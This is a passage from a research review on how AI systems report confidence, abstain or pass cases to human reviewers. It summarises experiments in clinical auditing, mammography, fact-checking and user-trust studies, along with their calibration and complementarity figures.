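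Lesaca proposes examining each refusal. Reviewers would ask whether the question left out something essential, such as the patient's kidney function or the stage of a pregnancy, and whether the tool pointed out what was missing. They would also ask how dangerous a wrong answer would have been and whether the tool directed the doctor to safer help. This would identify good refusals that look unnecessary when reviewers check only whether the tool's best guess was right. For example, the best guess might be the right dose even though the question omitted the patient's kidney function, but it would still have been better to request that information.

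Lesaca also wants scores to reflect the harm a mistake could do. AA-Omniscience deducts as many points for a wrong date as for a wrong drug dose, so a model's net score is a poor guide to the harm its mistakes would cause in a clinic.

### Counting the cases that a system passes on

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, propose judging the AI and the people who check its work as one system. Let $c$ be the AI's coverage, $a$ its accuracy on the cases it handles alone, and $h$ the reviewers' accuracy on the cases it passes on. The share of all cases that end with the right result is then

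$$R = c\,a + (1-c)\,h$$

An abstention rate gives only $1-c$, the share of cases the model doesn't answer. In Chatrath and colleagues' test, Claude Sonnet 5 abstained on 29.6% of cases and was right on about 84% of the rest. At that same abstention rate, the system as a whole is right on 86% of cases if reviewers get 90% of the unanswered cases right, 77% if they get 60% right, and 59% if nobody takes those cases up.

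The test used 750 questions for auditing hospital care, such as whether an intensive care patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The AI searches the patient's record, applies the medical standard, and gives a verdict with a stated confidence. If the confidence is below a threshold, the case goes to a clinician.

Chatrath and colleagues used half the cases to choose a threshold for each of 16 systems and the other half to test it. Their target was to get at least 76% of all cases right, but they added a five-point margin and aimed for 81% when choosing the threshold, because a threshold that only just meets a target on past cases will often miss it on new ones. To pass, a system also needed a 95% lower confidence bound of at least 76% on the new cases. Across a range of targets, 95% of the chosen thresholds passed with the five-point margin and only 46% without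 it.

The table shows six of the systems. The first three columns of figures come from the cases used to choose the threshold, and the last two come from the new cases. Accuracy on the less confident half is calculated from the published accuracies on all cases and on the more confident half.

| System | Accuracy alone | AUROC of stated confidence | Accuracy on its less confident half | Cases sent to a clinician | Right overall |
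|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7% | 0.68 | 68% | 22.4% | 83.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 0.68 | 61% | 29.6% | 85.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 0.60 | 66% | 39.2% | 82.8% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 66.4% | 0.68 | 53% | 33.9% | 80.9% |
| Qwen-3.7-Plus | 66.4% | 0.71 | 53% | 61.9% | 87.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 0.56 | 67% | 100% | 90.0% |

Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 are almost equally accurate on their own, but GPT-5.4 needs a third more human review to meet the same target. Its confidence is worse at separating right verdicts from wrong ones, so it has to send more cases to people to remove enough mistakes.

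Sending clinicians the cases a system is least confident about catches a disproportionate number of its mistakes. But all 16 systems were right on more than half of the cases in their less confident half, so a hospital that sent those cases for review would pay clinicians mainly to confirm correct verdicts.

How finely a model reports its confidence matters too. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different confidence values in the whole test. No threshold between them met the target, so it could pass only by sending every case to a clinician. Qwen-3.7-Plus had the best AUROC of all 16 systems but needed much more review than MiniMax-M3, because the nearest available threshold overshot the target by 11 points. Comparing systems at a single target can therefore mislead. GLM-5.2 sent only 10.9% of cases for review and got an estimated 76.2% right overall, but it failed because the lower bound of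 that estimate, 72.5%, was below the target.

The main weakness of these results is that no clinician reviewed the passed-on cases. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would get 90% of them right, whichever system passed them on. They also calculated the lowest reviewer accuracy at which each system would still pass: 68% for Sonnet 5, 81% for GPT-5.4 and 89% for GPT-5.6 Luna. A hospital could compare these figures with its own reviewers' accuracy, which it should measure on a sample of passed-on cases because they may be harder than ordinary ones.

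If clinicians are assumed to be right 90% of the time, sending every case to a clinician gives the best result. No system reached 90% accuracy on the cases it kept at any threshold, so keeping cases always lowered the overall success rate. With Sonnet 5, a hospital would avoid about 70% of the reviews and get about 4 percentage points fewer cases right. That may be a worthwhile trade, but it isn't complementarity, because the combination is less accurate than clinicians alone.

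In 150 of the audit's 750 cases, the correct verdict was that the record lacked the necessary data or was medically ambiguous. An AI that gave this verdict was right, and its confidence in the verdict separately determined whether a clinician should check it. UpToDate Expert AI's 19% refusal rate, by contrast, may combine correct refusals of questions that couldn't be answered as written with refusals that came from doubt about questions that did have an answer.

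### Evidence from breast cancer screening

A large trial did measure what happened when people shared work with AI, though the AI was not a language model. Gommers and colleagues (2026) reported in *The Lancet* on about 106,000 Swedish women who had mammograms. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other, software scored each mammogram for cancer risk. Most then went to one radiologist, and those with the highest scores went to two.

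Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and caused no more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings, some of which screening may have missed, were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant. Interim results had shown a 44% reduction in the radiologists' reading workload. The trial followed women whose mammograms had only one reader as well as those whose mammograms had two, so these figures include the effects of giving some cases less attention, which Chatrath and colleagues had to assume.

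The trial doesn't show that self-confidence works, however, because a risk score is not confidence in an answer. If the score were an exact probability of cancer, then at a risk of 2% the software would be 98% confident that there is no cancer, and at 90% it would be 90% confident that there is one. It would be least confident at 50%, so a system that referred cases only for low confidence would send the 50% case for extra reading before the 90% case. The Swedish system gave extra reading to the cases with the highest risk, regardless of the software's confidence, because missing a cancer does so much harm. The radiologists also saw the software's findings as they read, which may have improved detection as much as the way the trial divided the work.

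## User experiments: telling people how confident the model is

Suppose the clinic's assistant tells a patient that ibuprofen is safe with his tablets and adds that it is 60% sure. The number can change how likely he thinks the answer is to be right (belief), whether he follows it (reliance), and whether he makes the right choice (accuracy). Most experiments measure only one or two of these outcomes, and improving one doesn't necessarily improve the others. For example, the patient may rightly doubt a wrong answer but still not know the right one.

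### What models know and what users think they know

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) studied how much people believe a language model's answers. Each of the 301 participants read a model's answers to 40 questions, with explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 had answered multiple-choice questions ranging from high-school to professional level, and GPT-4o mini had answered trivia questions. Participants never saw the model's confidence, which was calculated from its token probabilities.

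The calibration gap is the difference in calibration error between users' confidence in the model's answers and the model's own confidence. The discrimination gap is the same difference in AUROC, so it measures how much worse users are than the model at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

In the first experiment, 122 participants read the models' ordinary explanations. In the second, another 179 read explanations stating that the model was not sure, somewhat sure or sure, regardless of its actual confidence. To estimate the effect of accurate wording, the researchers kept only the judgments where the wording happened to match the model's confidence. For GPT-3.5, "not sure" counted as a match at confidence up to 65%, and "sure" at confidence above 75%. Calibration error is in percentage points.

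| | GPT-3.5: calibration error | AUROC | PaLM 2: calibration error | AUROC | GPT-4o mini: calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own confidence | 10.4 | 0.75 | 15.4 | 0.75 | 14.1 | 0.78 |
| Users, ordinary explanations | 26.4 | 0.59 | 29.1 | 0.60 | 16.5 | 0.59 |
| Users, matched wording | 15.0 | 0.69 | 22.5 | 0.65 | 11.1 | 0.69 |

With ordinary explanations, users were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, and they mostly trusted the models too much on the multiple-choice questions. Matching the explanations' wording to the model's confidence closed between a third and two thirds of the discrimination gap. It also closed about half of the calibration gap for PaLM 2, 70% for GPT-3.5 and all of it for GPT-4o mini.

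These figures are somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the cut-offs that gave the best results on the same judgments. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, users' AUROC was 0.65 and their calibration error was 20.3 points, which is still better than with ordinary explanations. Nobody in the experiment used an assistant whose wording reliably matched its confidence, so the experiment can't show whether users would learn to trust such wording more over time.

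The second experiment also varied the length of the explanations. Long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. A third version gave only the answer and how sure the model was. Users were more confident in answers with longer explanations but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that models may write overly convincing explanations because companies train them on human ratings, and people tend to prefer longer, more detailed replies.

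### Why better beliefs did not produce better answers

On the multiple-choice questions, participants also chose their own answer after seeing the model's. They picked the model's answer 82% of the time. Overall, they were right about as often as the model (51% against 52% with GPT-3.5, and 45% against 47% with PaLM 2). When they picked a different answer, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. Matching the wording to the model's confidence improved participants' beliefs about whether the model was right, but it didn't make their own answers more accurate.

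A short calculation suggests why. Suppose a question has four options, the model's answer has probability $p$ of being right, and the user knows nothing about the subject. The other three options share the remaining probability, so switching to one of them at random pays only if

$$\frac{1-p}{3} > p, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p < \frac14$$

A model that picks the most probable of four options always has at least 25% confidence in it. So a user who could otherwise only guess would have no reason to switch answers, even if he knew the model's exact confidence. Knowing it would help him only if he could do something other than guess, such as phone the pharmacist, and the experiment didn't offer that choice.

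### Newer models

The three models are old, but their own confidence was about as informative as is typical. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews published results on factual questions and finds AUROCs mostly between 0.70 and 0.85.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, tested users with somewhat newer models. Participants answered yes-or-no reasoning questions and gave their confidence. Some then saw an answer from GPT-4o, o1 or Llama 3.1, while others saw both the answer and the model's stated confidence. All could then revise their responses. On their own, participants were right 66% of the time and overconfident by about 4 points. Seeing the model's answer raised their accuracy by roughly 6 or 7 points, whether or not they also saw its confidence. But their overconfidence rose by 4.2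 points when they saw only the answer and by 7.6 points when they also saw the model's confidence.

The two experiments gave people different information, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with the one for matched wording. Steyvers and colleagues based the wording on token probabilities, and their models sometimes wrote "I am not sure". In the newer experiment, the stated confidence was nearly always high. For GPT-4o and o1, a 10-point drop in stated confidence went with a drop of about 25 points in accuracy. At that rate, a model that is right 83% of the time when it reports 100% would be right only about 58% of the time when it reports 90%, and few users would guess that from the number. Answers with a stated confidence of 80–90% made participants more sure of themselves but no more accurate.

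Nearly all the benefit went to participants who had been unsure. Among those with below-median confidence, accuracy rose by 8.6 points when they were given only the model's answer and by 11.9 points when they were also given its confidence, but overconfidence rose by 7.0 and 14.1 points respectively. The more confident half barely changed. Sun and colleagues also show mathematically that greater overconfidence can outweigh a gain in accuracy when people decide how much to stake on an answer. For example, a patient who is right about his tablets more often but has become far too sure of himself may stop checking with the pharmacist when he is wrong.

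### Probabilities or explanations

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, measured reliance and accuracy directly. In one experiment, 80 university students answered ten logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. The researchers chose the questions so that ChatGPT-5 got six right and four wrong. All the students saw the model's answers, and three of the four groups also saw additional information. "Agreement" below is how often people chose the model's answer when it was right, and "recovery" is how often they found the right answer when the model was wrong.

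| Shown with the model's answer | Agreement | Recovery | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Explanation by a human expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Explanation by the model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Accuracy is 0.6 times agreement plus 0.4 times recovery. Agreement has more weight because the model was usually right, so accuracy fell when the probabilities raised recovery by 7.5 points and lowered agreement by the same amount. Three of the four groups scored below the 60% they would have got by accepting every answer. The model's explanations helped people accept its right answers and correct its wrong ones, although people still missed more than half of its mistakes. The 72.5% is above the model's score, but the experiment had no group that worked unaided, so it can't establish complementarity.

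In the other task, students picked the missing panel of a visual pattern from eight options. The AI was again right on six of ten puzzles. The 20 students who worked alone scored 24.6%, and the four groups of 20 that saw an AI's answer scored between 53.5% and 60.5%. The group shown probabilities scored highest, but the four groups did not differ significantly. Students shown the model's explanations recovered from 16.2% of its mistakes, compared with 37.5% for those shown probabilities, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance.

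Probabilities may have done relatively better on the puzzles partly because they carried more information there. They came from the output scores of DCNet, a network built for such puzzles, and were often spread over several options, which let people see when it was unsure. On the law-school questions, ChatGPT-5 stated its probabilities directly and often gave very high ones to wrong answers. Explanations did relatively better on the law-school questions, perhaps because a reader can compare a verbal explanation with a verbal argument line by line, but has to translate a description of shapes back into a picture. ChatGPT-5 also had to comment on every option, which may make it easier to notice a better one, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which explained the puzzles, only had to defend its choice. Because the task, the model and the kind of explanation changed together, the experiments can't separate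 these causes.

Cohen and colleagues also calculated how accurate the answers would have been if software had used the probabilities instead of the students. The software would accept DCNet's answer whenever its top probability was more than 10 points above the next, and otherwise keep the student's answer. That would have raised accuracy from 60.5% to 69.5%. Recovery would have fallen from 37.5% to 31.2%, but agreement would have risen from 75.8% to 95.0%. The students rejected too many right answers even though they had useful information. The calculation used data from only 20 students and puzzles with a fixed share of AI errors, but it is another reason to let software apply a threshold where it can.

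### Explanations and false trust

An explanation can make people more confident without making them more accurate. In a smaller puzzle experiment by the same researchers, 27 students answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation. After they saw the answer, their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8%, while their confidence fell slightly, from 3.66 to 3.61 on a five-point scale. After they saw the explanation, their confidence rose to 3.81, while their accuracy fell slightly to 48.8%. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found a larger mismatch between confidence and accuracy when 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. With GPT-4's explanations, their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

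*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) studied people who could not easily check a model's answers. The researchers recruited 125 high-school graduates to judge whether the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 had correctly solved problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person saw eight answers, four of them wrong, in one of five formats. The researchers define false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong.

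| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Arguments for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them, and that only arguments for and against improve people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The table supports this only in part. False trust was highest when people saw no explanation. The gap between the acceptance of right and wrong answers was as large with the full reasoning (21.0 points) as with arguments for and against (20.8), compared with 6.2 for the answer alone. Arguments for the answer did increase the acceptance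 of wrong answers, from 54.2% to 58.0%, but each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the difference is about four judgments. The clearest advantage of arguments for and against is that people accepted the fewest wrong answers, which suits a clinic where accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one.

Participants' ratings of the explanations were a poor guide to their value. Participants found the one-sided arguments helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer in 83.0% of cases, although a different model had written those arguments afterwards. They found the AI's actual reasoning helpful in only 56.5% of cases. When they found the reasoning helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers, and 43.9% of those were wrong. A clinic that chose its assistant's format by asking patients which explanation they liked could therefore pick the one that makes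 mistakes hardest to notice.

### Telling people where an AI is weak

Another approach is to tell people what kinds of cases an AI gets wrong. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, tested this with 272 participants who predicted whether someone's income was above $80,000. The AI that helped them was a statistical program, not a language model, and it was right on 32 of 40 cases. The researchers trained a second program on the AI's mistakes to sort people into groups by traits such as age and education. Participants then saw, for example, that the AI was right 82.5% of the time for similar individuals.

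People without an AI scored 78.0%. Those who saw only its predictions scored 79.0%, and those who were also told once that it was 80% accurate scored 79.6%. People who saw its accuracy for similar individuals scored 81.5%, and people who saw an ordinary confidence score for each prediction scored 82.5%. Only these last two groups did significantly better than people working alone. They also scored slightly above the AI's 80%, which would be complementarity, but the researchers did not test that difference.

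The researchers selected the AI's mistakes so that the confidence score and the accuracy for similar individuals were both suitably low in half of them and misleadingly high in the other half. Compared with people who saw only predictions, those who also saw one of these numbers followed the AI's wrong predictions less often when the number was low but more often when it was high. Showing confidence therefore helps people catch some mistakes but makes others more convincing, and the balance depends on how well the confidence distinguishes correct predictions from wrong ones. Behzad and colleagues report that participants relied on the AI with slightly better judgement when they saw accuracy for similar individuals than when they saw confidence scores, but the difference was not statistically significant. The groups did not differ in their reported trust in the AI or their understanding of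 it.

### Effects on people's confidence in themselves

An AI's confidence can also change how people see their own ability. In *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 270 people each made 120 income predictions, 40 alone, then 40 with an AI, then 40 alone again. The AI was again a statistical program, right 80% of the time with an average confidence of 80.4%. For each case with the AI, people gave their own prediction and confidence before seeing the AI's, so the experiment could separate their confidence in themselves from their confidence in the AI.

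During the second stage, participants' average confidence in their own predictions moved closer to the AI's. About 70% of this shift remained in the third stage, when the AI was gone. The shift happened whether the AI advised them, shared the decision or made it alone while they watched. Their accuracy, about 64% without help, did not change. Most participants were already overconfident but less confident than the AI, so moving towards it made their calibration worse. For example, someone who is right 64% of the time becomes more overconfident by moving from 72% to 76% confidence.

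In the first stage, more confident participants were slightly more accurate (a correlation of 0.17), but in the later stages the correlation was no longer statistically significant (0.06 and then 0.03). That is a problem for any system that lets either the person or the AI decide, depending on which is more confident. One version of the experiment used this rule, and its teams made less accurate decisions when their human member was worse calibrated (a correlation of −0.43). If a clinic's pharmacists pick up confidence from its AI assistant in this way, their own confidence becomes a poorer guide to which questions they should handle.

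The experiment had no group that worked without an AI throughout, and every participant saw the same level of AI confidence, so practice may account for some of the change. Other studies suggest that similar effects occur with language models. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), showing a model's uncertainty about its whole answer lowered people's confidence in their own answers from 4.25 to 4.09 out of 5. Marking uncertainty on each token did not significantly change people's confidence, but it made them agree with the model more often. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people were slightly more confident in their decisions when the AI's certainty was high, while the type of explanation made no difference. People can also overrate themselves without seeing any confidence score. According to PsyPost's *Users of generative AI struggle to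 accurately assess their own competence*, people who used ChatGPT on a 20-question test got about 13 right, roughly three more than an earlier group without it, but thought they had got 17 right.

In the income experiment, participants' confidence moved less towards the AI's when Li and colleagues told them after each prediction whether it was right. By the third stage, their confidence was no longer significantly closer to the AI's than at the start. A clinic could similarly show pharmacists at regular intervals how their own past decisions turned out, though it would often learn the right answer only weeks later, if at all.

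## User experiments: handing uncertain cases to people

A system can use an AI's confidence to choose which cases to give people, instead of telling them how confident the AI is. The benefit depends on how well people handle the cases where the AI's confidence is low, and on whether knowing that the AI has passed them a case changes their decisions. Two experiments from 2025 examined these questions separately, one with online fact-checkers and the other with hospital clinicians.

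### Dividing the work by confidence

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested the first at Google DeepMind. The task was to judge whether each of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini chatbot was accurate. Each sentence had a reference verdict from three trained fact-checkers.

The AI fact-checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had trained to split a sentence into claims, search the web, select quotations, reason about each claim and give a verdict. It checked every sentence 50 times. Software discarded attempts in the wrong format, leaving about 33 per sentence. It then took the most common verdict among them as the AI's answer, and the share of attempts that gave that verdict as the AI's confidence. Confidence ranged from 50% to 100% because there were only two possible verdicts.

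In the first round, 475 people recruited online rated the sentences without any AI. Each sentence got 5.5 ratings on average, and the majority rating became the people's verdict. Jain and colleagues then calculated the result of keeping the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and using the people's verdict otherwise. The first column of figures below is calculated from the other two.

| | 1,638 confident sentences | 280 uncertain sentences | All 1,918 |
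|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 92% | 60.5% | 87.7% |
| People, by majority | 82% | 71.3% | 80.6% |
| AI on confident sentences, people on the rest | 92% | 71.3% | 89.3% |

The gain is the share of sentences that people take over multiplied by their lead on those sentences:

$$\frac{280}{1918}\times(71.3-60.5)\approx 0.146\times 10.8\approx 1.6\text{ points}$$

That is about 30 more correct verdicts. People were less accurate than the AI overall, but their accuracy dropped less on the uncertain sentences. It was 11 points lower on these than on the confident ones, while the AI's was 32 points lower. The combination was more accurate than either people or the AI alone, a result called complementarity.

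The result is slightly inflated because Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they tested it on, although a range of thresholds below 74% also beat the AI alone. Majority voting also raised it. In the second round, a single unaided person was right on 67.3% of the uncertain sentences. At that rate, the gain would be about 1 point, which is closer to what a clinic with one pharmacist on duty could expect.

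### What to show the person who takes over

The second round tested whether the AI could help people with the sentences it was unsure about. Jain and colleagues compared ten groups of about 72 people. One group worked unaided. Eight saw different parts of the AI's output (search results, selected quotations, reasoning, verdicts and confidence). The last group saw a debate, with one AI-generated argument that the sentence was accurate and another that it was not.

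The table gives individual accuracy on the 280 uncertain sentences for three of the conditions. The 45% is calculated from the other figures.

| Shown to people | Accuracy | When the AI's verdict was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

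Search results with quotations were the only form of help that significantly raised accuracy. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts helped people more when the AI was right but misled them when it was wrong, and it was wrong on 40% of these sentences. Quotations can be useful even when the AI draws the wrong conclusion from them, because readers can judge the evidence themselves.

Showing the verdict with the AI's confidence also caused over-reliance, even though that confidence never exceeded 62% on these sentences. Showing the verdict alone had no significant effect. However, one of the displays without a significant effect did nearly as much harm as the verdict with confidence, so the experiment doesn't clearly show that adding the confidence figure made things worse.

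Search results without selected quotations made almost no difference (68.7%). The debate group had the lowest accuracy, 64.9%, but this was not significantly below the unaided group's. Arguments for and against an answer had looked more promising in the experiment by Palod and colleagues. Jain and colleagues point out that their AI was not trained to argue both sides and that the debate gave people twice as much text as the next longest display.

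The researchers also offered some participants a bonus equal to their hourly pay for reaching 80% accuracy, but the AI's reasoning and verdicts still misled people. People spent longer on each sentence with every form of assistance than without it.

### Why the help faded

Jain and colleagues collected more ratings so that they could use majority voting with the quotations. The majority was now right on 84.5% of the uncertain sentences, which raised accuracy across all 1,918 sentences to 91.3%, from 89.3% with unaided people.

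This comparison exaggerates the value of the quotations. The unaided ratings came from the first round, while people who had practised the task in earlier rounds could give the new ratings. The second round gives a fairer comparison because it tested the conditions at the same time on different people. In that round, quotations raised individual accuracy by 6 points on the uncertain sentences, or about 0.9 points across the whole set.

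By a later round, practice had raised the accuracy of unaided individuals from the same pool from 75.1% to 82.7% on all sentences. Dividing the work by confidence still helped, raising accuracy to 90.3% when the people worked unaided. Accuracy was practically the same (90.5%) when they were given quotations, and lower (88.9%) when they were given everything the AI had produced.

The most likely reason is that people had learned to do for themselves what the quotations had helped them do. On the uncertain sentences, less practised people were 73.3% accurate with quotations, and practised people were 74.1% accurate without them. The AI's verdicts could still mislead practised people, whose accuracy fell to 70.0% when they saw its full output. Some of the improvement may also have come from better raters being more likely to return. Either way, a clinic that finds a display helpful for new pharmacists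 should test it again once they are experienced.

### When the AI improves

The AI's progress can also remove the benefit of dividing the work. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, ran a separate fact-checking experiment in which GPT-4o estimated the probability $x$ that a statement was true. If this probability is well calibrated, software that follows it is right with probability $\max(x, 1-x)$. The researchers measured how often people were right when they saw the same estimate, and called this $V(x)$. By the earlier rule for deferring to a helper, and ignoring the cost of people's time, the software should decide alone whenever

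$$\max(x,\,1-x) > V(x)$$

For example, it should keep the statements that it rates 95% likely to be true if people would get only 88% of them right.

Agarwal and colleagues used these measurements to predict the accuracy of five ways of dividing work between people and the AI, then tested all five. Each prediction was within 1.6 percentage points of the measured accuracy. The best policy let the AI handle the cases where it was confident and gave people the rest along with its estimate. Leaving out the estimate made no detectable difference, so the benefit came from dividing the work rather than from advising people.

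When the AI was confident, people gave its estimate too little weight, mainly because they were too confident in their own judgement. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, people gave too much weight to verdicts that the AI had low confidence in. The tasks and displays differed, but both results are consistent with people adjusting too little to the AI's confidence.

In an August 2026 update, Agarwal and colleagues used the earlier human results, without running a new experiment, to estimate what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol replaced GPT-4o. The best policy would still give people a substantial share of the statements, though far fewer than before. Its advantage over full automation would be negligible. In a hypothetical case where people handled 5% of cases and were 4 points more accurate on them than the model, overall accuracy would rise by only 0.2 points.

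### Clinicians who knew that the AI had stepped aside

The theory of deferral assumes that people decide a deferred case as they would have without AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction*, tested this with 259 clinicians in nine American states. The clinicians read the records of patients with acute respiratory failure, drawn from 45 real cases. For each patient, they judged which, if any, of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD, a long-term lung disease) were causes, and chose treatments.

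The AI, which was not a language model, combined a neural network that read chest X-rays with a program that used the patient's health records. It gave each of the three conditions a score from 0 to 100. It made 135 predictions for the 45 patients, and 75% of those predictions were right.

The researchers, rather than the AI's confidence score, determined when the AI deferred. They hid 28 predictions with an average accuracy of 10%. The other 107 had an average accuracy of 91%. This let the researchers study people's reactions separately from the quality of the confidence score, but a real score would hide more correct predictions and show more wrong ones.

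Each clinician first assessed three patients without AI, then six with it. Three of those six patients had at least one prediction from the bad group. Clinicians were randomly assigned either to see every prediction (125 clinicians) or to see the message "the model defers to you" in place of the bad ones (134 clinicians). The table covers only the 28 conditions where the AI was mostly wrong.

| | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Wrong predictions hidden |
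|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 66% | 56% | 64% |
| Missed, when the condition was present | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| Wrongly diagnosed, when it was absent | 27% | 43% | 21% |
| Correct treatment decisions | 64% | 53% | 58% |

Hiding the wrong predictions brought diagnostic accuracy almost back to where it was without AI, but clinicians made fewer unnecessary diagnoses and missed more real ones than they had without it. Missed diagnoses rose from 39% to 46%, a relative increase of 18%, and missed treatments rose by 35%. Only the increase in missed treatments was statistically significant.

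The change in the kind of mistake matters when one kind does more harm. Out of 100 conditions that are present and 100 that are absent, clinicians without AI miss 39 and wrongly diagnose 27, for 66 mistakes. Clinicians with the AI's predictions hidden miss 46 and wrongly diagnose 21, for 67. If a wrong diagnosis counts as one unit of harm and a missed condition as three, the total harm is 144 without AI, 159 with the predictions hidden and 175 with them shown. In that case, hiding bad predictions is better than showing them but worse than having no AI for those conditions.

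The AI also helped clinicians where it was right. On the other 107 conditions, their accuracy rose from 80% without AI to 85% in the group that saw every prediction and 86% in the group with some hidden. Averaged across both sets of conditions, weighted by size, accuracy was about 77% without AI, 79% with every prediction shown and 81% with the bad ones hidden. This rough calculation suggests that clinicians and AI together could be more accurate than either clinicians alone or the AI alone, which scored 75%, if a system could identify its bad predictions as well as the researchers did.

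Staff with less training seemed to depend more on the AI. Wrong predictions lowered the diagnostic accuracy of physician assistants and nurse practitioners from 72% to 51%, and hiding those predictions raised it to 66%. For physicians, accuracy fell from 65% to 59% with wrong predictions and was 63% when they were hidden. The study was too small to test the difference between the groups.

### How people read silence

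When the AI deferred and showed no score, clinicians may have assumed that nothing was wrong. A doctor who sees high scores for pneumonia and heart failure, but none for COPD, could easily conclude that the AI had found no sign of COPD. Jabbour and colleagues tried to prevent this. Before seeing any deferrals, clinicians had to answer a question correctly to show they understood that the AI could defer whether or not it had predicted the condition. But clinicians who pass such a check may still not apply the rule while reading a patient's record.

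In this study, people had reason to look harder at conditions for which the model's answer was hidden. Always choosing the more common answer would have been right on 53.5% of these conditions, so about half of them were present, compared with about a third of all 135 conditions.

Jabbour and colleagues suggest two other explanations. The scores still on the screen may bring those conditions to mind more easily, so clinicians pay less attention to the condition whose score is hidden. Clinicians also rated cases with deferrals as slightly harder (1.27 on a four-point scale, compared with 1.17 without AI), and may have switched to slower, more analytic thinking. The researchers cite evidence that clinicians make more diagnostic errors when they think this way.

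The order of the cases may also have contributed. Clinicians always saw the three patients without AI first, so tiredness or haste could have increased missed diagnoses in later cases. This fits the finding that missed diagnoses were about as common when wrong predictions were shown (44%) as when they were hidden (46%). Order can't explain why unnecessary diagnoses fell when the predictions were hidden, unless clinicians became less willing to diagnose anything as they went on.

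For the clinic's assistant, the risk is greatest when it answers only part of a question. If a pharmacist asks whether a patient's three drugs interact with ibuprofen, and the assistant warns about one, clears another and leaves the third blank, the pharmacist may assume that the third is safe to combine with it. A message such as "not checked: please check this drug yourself" might prevent that, but Jabbour and colleagues tested only one wording.

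### Effects on later advice

An abstention can also change how people treat the advice that follows. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) gave 455 people eight decisions about personal finance. Participants chose an option, saw the AI's advice and could then change their choice. The AI advised one group on every decision. It told the other group that it would advise only when its input was likely to help, and it replied "No advice available" on two of the four decisions from the third to the sixth. The researchers chose those two decisions at random rather than by the AI's confidence.

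Both groups received advice on the last two decisions. Among the 30% of participants who rated their financial skills highest, 53.3% accepted the advice if the AI had previously abstained, compared with 38.2% if it had always advised. Among the others, the figures were 68.1% and 73.4%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Abstention seems to have kept the self-rated experts willing to accept the AI's advice. Wolczynski and colleagues looked at questions that these participants had initially answered wrongly. When the AI always advised, acceptance fell from 56.7% in the early decisions to 41.4% later. When it sometimes abstained, acceptance rose from 60.6% to 67.2%. The experts also reported less mental effort with the abstaining AI, but the researchers attribute only about 2 percentage points of the higher acceptance to the reduced effort.

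The experiment gave people only good advice, so it can't show whether they became better at rejecting bad advice. A clinic still has reason to expect its pharmacists and patients to react differently. A pharmacist might pay more attention to an assistant that offers advice less often, while a patient who depends on it might trust it less after a few refusals.

### Comparing the two designs

*Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) distinguishes systems that determine who makes a decision from those that determine what a human decision-maker sees. Jain and colleagues' system does the first, because it accepts the AI's verdict without human review on sentences where the AI is confident. Jabbour and colleagues' system does the second, because a clinician makes every diagnosis and the system controls only which predictions the clinician sees.

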